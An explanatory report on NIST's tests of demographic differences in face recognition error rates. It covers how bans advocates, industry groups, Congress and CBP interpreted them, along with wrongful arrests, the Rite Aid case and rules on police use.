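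Much of that gap comes from comparing people of different ages and sexes. Among women aged 35 to 50, the Innovatrics algorithm had about 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons for Poland, 80 for Mexico and 155 for Nigeria. The figures for imperial-002 in 2019 were 7.6, 110 and 120. The Nigerian rate was about 16 times the Polish rate for both algorithms, while the Mexican rate was about 8 times the Polish rate for the newer algorithm and 14 times for imperial-002. A later submission date therefore doesn't guarantee smaller differences, though two algorithms from different companies can't establish a trend.

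NIST has also extended its search tests beyond black and white Americans. According to its 2025 guide, the current gallery contains 727,975 border crossing photos of 349,746 adults born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe. The search photos are higher-quality application portraits. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that FPIR is 0.002 for Eastern European women.

The guide picks out some contrasting results:

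- In one result, FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. At that rate, about 40% of searches for East Asian women who weren't enrolled returned a candidate.
- In another, FPIR for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women.
- One algorithm had no group with more than three times the FPIR of Eastern European women.

The first two ratios partly reflect the number of people from each group in the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST adjusts for this by dividing each group's FPIR by the group's size in the gallery, which gives an "implied FMR". This reduces the 200-fold difference to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold difference to about 50-fold. The adjustment assumes that an algorithm compares the photo with each enrolled face separately, so it may be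 wrong for algorithms that don't.

Large differences remain common. The guide charts 38 search algorithms, including some old ones such as NEC-3. For more than half of them, over 5% of searches for East Asian women who weren't enrolled wrongly returned another East Asian woman, compared with the 0.2% target for Eastern European women. False positives were generally at least ten times rarer between people of different regions or sexes than between people of the same region and sex.

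Overall accuracy has improved more clearly. As a demonstration, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. In 2026 they ranked it first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed his face in full profile. One man's photos can't show whether accuracy differs between groups. NIST's broader tests also show that leading algorithms miss few people when the photos are good and fairly recent.

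Age is still a major exception. In a test of a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024, searches made ten years after enrolment missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who had been young teenagers in their first photo. Faces change quickly at that age, and Grother noted that some algorithms performed much better than others.

NIST's 2025 guide says that some developers have addressed demographic differences since 2019, but that leading algorithms still generally make more errors on some groups than others. The groups with the most false positives are broadly the same as in 2019. In June 2026, Grother advised operators to monitor false positives in use, find out which people the system confuses, and raise the threshold where necessary. He also advised them to avoid algorithms with large demographic differences and to press developers to fix those differences.

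## How the report was used in policy debates

NIST published its report at the end of a year when communities from Massachusetts to California banned government use of face recognition, as the campaign site Privacy SOS noted. Civil liberties groups took the findings as official proof of racial bias and a reason for wider bans, while companies and allied analysts took them as proof that the best algorithms had little or no bias. Both sides could quote NIST accurately because the results varied widely by algorithm, type of error and type of search.

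### The argument for a ban

On the day NIST published the report, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that "even government scientists" were now confirming that face recognition was "flawed and biased" (The Next Web, *Federal study*, 2019). He warned that one false match could lead to a missed flight, a long interrogation or a false arrest, and called on the FBI, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and local police to stop using the technology immediately.

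The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) presented NIST's findings alongside the group's call for a global moratorium. The campaign group Fight for the Future used the study to urge Congress to pass a ban, Common Dreams (2019) reported. The World Privacy Forum (2019) was milder, saying that the industry needed to do more about demographic effects. In Congress, Bennie Thompson, the Democratic chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Panel Asks DHS to Shed Light on Face Recognition Tech's Accuracy*.

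The "100 times" figure came from NIST's own announcement, which gave it as the top of a range that depended on the algorithm and applied to false positives in one-to-one comparison. Some groups dropped these qualifications. A campaign sheet from the ACLU of Massachusetts said that black and Asian people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be "misidentified". That word also covers false non-matches, and black people had the lowest rates of those in the mugshots. EPIC followed the one-to-one figure with a statement that African American women had the highest false positive rates. That finding came from NIST's search trials, whereas American Indians had the highest rates in the one-to-one mugshot test.

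Calling face recognition as a whole biased hides the variation between algorithms. Several algorithms developed in China did not produce more false matches for East Asians, and NIST could not detect demographic differences in false positives in some search algorithms. Buyers could therefore avoid much of the problem, but probably only if they chose carefully, because most of the algorithms had unequal error rates.

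The ACLU had always objected to surveillance as well as errors. Stanley added that face recognition, "accurate or not", made it possible to watch people constantly without suspecting them of anything. Fight for the Future had launched its campaign against face recognition in July 2019, five months before NIST published the report. The ACLU (2024) repeated both arguments when it asked federal law enforcement agencies to suspend their use of the technology. Equal error rates for everyone would answer the objection about bias but not the one about surveillance, which NIST's test doesn't address.

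### The argument from the best algorithms

In *The Critics Were Wrong* (January 2020), Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that governments should use only the most accurate algorithms and that these had no significant demographic bias. They examined 17 verification and 10 identification algorithms. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020), a paper for the Security Industry Association, a trade group, Parker argued that bias could not be inherent in the technology if some algorithms had "undetectable" differences.

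Parker's point about inherent bias is sound, at least for the groups that NIST tested. However, the undetectable differences were in false positives from NIST's search trials, so they don't show that one-to-one algorithms performed as evenly across groups.

McLaughlin and Castro's evidence on verification is weaker than it looks. They first noted that all 17 algorithms missed at most 0.49% of same-person pairs for black women and 0.85% for white men. Those errors are false non-matches, but NIST's main finding concerned false matches. On false matches, McLaughlin and Castro reported that more than half of the 17 algorithms had rates of 0.03% or lower for black men, Asian men and white women when the rate for white men was 0.01%. This comparison omits black women, Asian women and American Indians, who often had higher rates.

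At another threshold, they found seven algorithms with no difference between white men, black men, Asian men and white women. The rate for white men at that threshold was 0.001%, the lowest that NIST showed in its mugshot results for both types of error. Groups with the same reported rate of 0.001% could therefore still have different rates below it.

They also did not list NIST's charts of false matches by country of birth among their sources for the verification results. One of their 17 algorithms, imperial-002, falsely matched Vietnamese faces about fifty times as often as Polish ones, so an algorithm could be highly accurate overall and still have large demographic differences. The imperial-002 result also weakens a biometrics association's claim, described in Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*, that large differences occurred in the poorest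 algorithms and that nobody would use those algorithms.

### Why small error rates still matter

Parker also argued that even the higher rates were low in absolute terms. In the mugshot test, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate (FMR) above 1% for any group, though a 1% FMR is a loose standard for a security system.

McLaughlin and Castro cited an algorithm from the company Camvi. Its false match rate was 13 times as high for American Indian women as for white men, yet it made barely more than one false match per 10,000 comparisons of different American Indian women. At that rate, however, a system searching for an unenrolled American Indian woman among 10,000 enrolled American Indian women would wrongly return at least one of them in about 63% of searches. For white men and a gallery of 10,000 white men, the figure would be about 7%.

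They also estimated how NEC-3, a leading search algorithm, might perform in San Diego, where agencies made 25,102 searches of 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. They assumed that half of the people searched for were in the database and that the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for people who weren't. On those assumptions, NEC-3 would have made about 13 false positives and 33 misses in a year.

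The estimate also assumes photos as good as NIST's, and it doesn't break down the errors by demographic group. If police had instead asked for a fixed number of candidates, as investigators often do, all of the roughly 12,550 searches for people outside the gallery would have returned only wrong candidates.

The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) made a similar argument with newer data. It reported that the top 100 algorithms were more than 97.25% accurate even for the worst of 50 demographic groups. Whether that is good depends on the type of error. Failing to recognize 2.75% of genuine users would be tolerable for many door-entry systems, since most users could try again. A false match rate (FMR) of 2.75% would mean wrongly matching about one in 36 pairs of different people, roughly 900 times the target in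 NIST's main international test.

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains why the two sides can disagree about the same data. If an algorithm's error rates fall from 2% for men and 4% for women to 1% and 2%, the absolute gap halves, but women's rate is still twice men's. The Federation accepts that the ratio may not matter when both rates are tiny, but argues that a high ratio in good photos may predict a large absolute gap in bad ones, where errors are common.

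Differences in false match rates remain large even for leading algorithms. From NIST's March 2025 data, the Federation calculated that the ten best one-to-one algorithms falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, on average. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that differences between racial groups were only about 1.5-fold in practice. But this was a personal communication without published data, so it carries much less weight than NIST's measurements.

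### What NIST told Congress

Committee members presented both readings of the report at a hearing on 6 February 2020, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020). Thompson said the findings suggested some of the technology was not ready for wide use. Mike Rogers, the committee's senior Republican, replied that NIST had found no statistically detectable race or gender bias in the algorithms DHS was adopting. He placed McLaughlin and Castro's article and a Security Industry Association white paper in the record.

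Charles Romine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, testified that demographic differences were undetectable in the highest-performing search algorithms but present in most others. In one-to-one comparison, NIST found demographic effects for African Americans, Asians and others. In written testimony, Romine advised policy makers not to think of face recognition as "either always accurate or always error prone".

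Romine added that NIST could not verify whether an agency was running the same algorithm that a company had submitted for testing.

### Customs and Border Protection's defence

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares travellers' faces with photos from passports, visas and earlier border inspections. John Wagner, a senior CBP official, said in written testimony that the agency used an NEC algorithm, one of the 189 that NIST had evaluated. He cited NEC's high ranking and said that CBP's own data showed no measurable demographic difference in matching.

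Under questioning, Wagner said that CBP was running "an earlier version" and planned to switch to NEC-3 in March. Rogers, however, had claimed in his prepared statement that NIST found no bias in "the algorithm used by DHS". NIST had also tested NEC-2, but Wagner did not say whether CBP was using that version. The strong results for NEC-3 therefore supported CBP's planned upgrade more than the system it was using.

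CBP's own figures mainly concerned missed matches. Wagner said the system matched 97% to 98% of travellers and the rest could show their passports to an officer. This rate counted only travellers with a usable photo. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member, said an operational test had captured usable photos of only 80% of passengers, compared with an expected 97%. She said this was mostly because airlines went back to manual checks to speed up boarding. Wagner did not know what share of submitted photos failed CBP's quality standard.

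When another member asked about false positives, Wagner said he was not aware of any but that there might be "a small handful". False positives at a border are hard to notice because officers have little reason to look further once the system accepts an impostor as the passport's rightful owner. CBP had caught 252 impostors among 43.7 million people processed, but it could not count those who got through.

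CBP did have an advantage because it compared each traveller with a small gallery of at most a few thousand people. Parker likewise noted that a flight might have only 250 passengers. A small gallery reduces false positives for everyone but barely changes the ratio between groups.

CBP had meanwhile signed an agreement for NIST to test its programme. The tests were to cover the upgraded NEC algorithm and the full process in operation, according to Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition*. In July 2021, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, which tested 29 search algorithms on 567 simulated flight boardings of 420 passengers each. The best algorithm recognised every passenger on 428 flights when it had one earlier photo of each, and one algorithm did so on 545 flights when there were six photos per passenger on average.

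Sex and national origin made little difference to how often the software missed a match, though misses were slightly more common for women. This result supports CBP's claim that few travellers of any group would have trouble boarding. But NIST used photos from its earlier tests and did not examine cameras, which Grother called "an influential variable". Its announcement gave no demographic figures for false positives, the type of error that varied most between groups in the 2019 report.

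### Wrongful arrests

Parker wrote in 2020 that US police had used face recognition for more than a decade "without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest". The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of black people. The federation's accounts of four cases show that much went wrong after the face recognition search.

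| Person arrested | What police relied on | What should have raised doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | A match from a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face | Police had steered the victim towards identifying Gatlin |
| Robert Williams | A match from poor surveillance video, then an identification by an employee of the shop's insurance company | The face was in shadow, and police did not check Williams's alibi |
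| Porcha Woodruff | A face recognition match in a carjacking case | Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the suspect on video was not |
| Trevis Williams | A match, then the victim's choice from a photo line-up | Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description |

Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. In a separate case, a white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

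The known wrongful arrests can't confirm NIST's error rates, because calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of searches for people who weren't in the gallery. The New York City police made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in five years, but that total doesn't show how many searches they ran or how many arrests were mistaken. Higher false match rates for black people may help explain why most of the known victims are black. More frequent searches for black suspects, more black faces in mugshot galleries, or mistakes by witnesses and officers might also help explain it.

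People may not know that police used face recognition before arresting them, as the ACLU of Massachusetts pointed out. The small number of known cases therefore does not show that the differences NIST measured are harmless.

Image quality is one reason a laboratory result may not apply to an investigation. NIST used no surveillance images. The Federation showed that even a moderate loss of quality can matter. One leading algorithm missed about one match in 500 when comparing mugshots, but about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa photos. Some investigators have used images that no test would include. One detective, unable to get a result from a poor surveillance image, searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson because the suspect looked like him.

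The ACLU used this gap to argue against companies that advertise their test scores. In an article published by the ACLU of Florida, it argued that laboratories can't reproduce a particular police force's gallery, its worst images or the mistakes its officers make when choosing between candidates. This argument is compatible with the ACLU's use of the 2019 findings, because unequal errors on good photos are evidence of a problem even though a good score on such photos doesn't prove that a police search is safe.

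Human review is often proposed as the remedy. Romine told Congress that forensic examiners and algorithms working together had identified faces better than either alone, but those examiners were trained specialists. The Federation cites studies in which people missed many of an algorithm's errors, partly because people and software have difficulty with the same faces. People are also generally worse at recognising faces of races other than their own, so a reviewer may add to an algorithm's demographic differences.

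### The Rite Aid case

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods with large non-white populations. Acting on false alerts, employees followed and confronted customers, expelled some, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

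According to the Federation, the FTC found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly black and Asian communities. This is in the same direction as NIST's results, but it compares stores rather than groups of people photographed under the same conditions. Rite Aid had put low-quality images in its gallery, had not tested the system's accuracy and had no procedure for recording false alerts. Nobody can therefore tell how many of the errors came from the algorithm and how many from the photos, or compare the stores' rates directly with NIST's.

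The FTC's case rested on Rite Aid's failure to test the system, control image quality, train employees or take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, so the FTC did not have to make that separation. Even an algorithm with equal error rates would have exposed non-white customers to more false alerts, because the company had placed more of its cameras in their neighbourhoods.

### Rules on police use

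Governments have mostly responded by restricting how police use face recognition. Maryland limits it to certain serious crimes and requires the authorities to tell defence lawyers about its use. Montana and Utah require a warrant, and San Francisco and Boston have banned police use. Members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium on government use that Congress has not explicitly authorised.

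In its 2026 recommendations, the Federation suggests that governments use their purchasing rules to encourage or require companies to take part in tests like NIST's and publish the results. This would help close a gap in the 2019 study, for which Amazon did not submit its Rekognition system. In an earlier test by the ACLU, Rekognition had falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% instead of the 99% Amazon recommended for police.

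Better algorithms would not settle what police may do with a match. Under New York's police rules, a match is only a lead and does not justify an arrest by itself. Officers nevertheless arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a line-up. An algorithm selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well make the same mistake. Detroit now requires other evidence before police put someone found through face recognition in a line-up.
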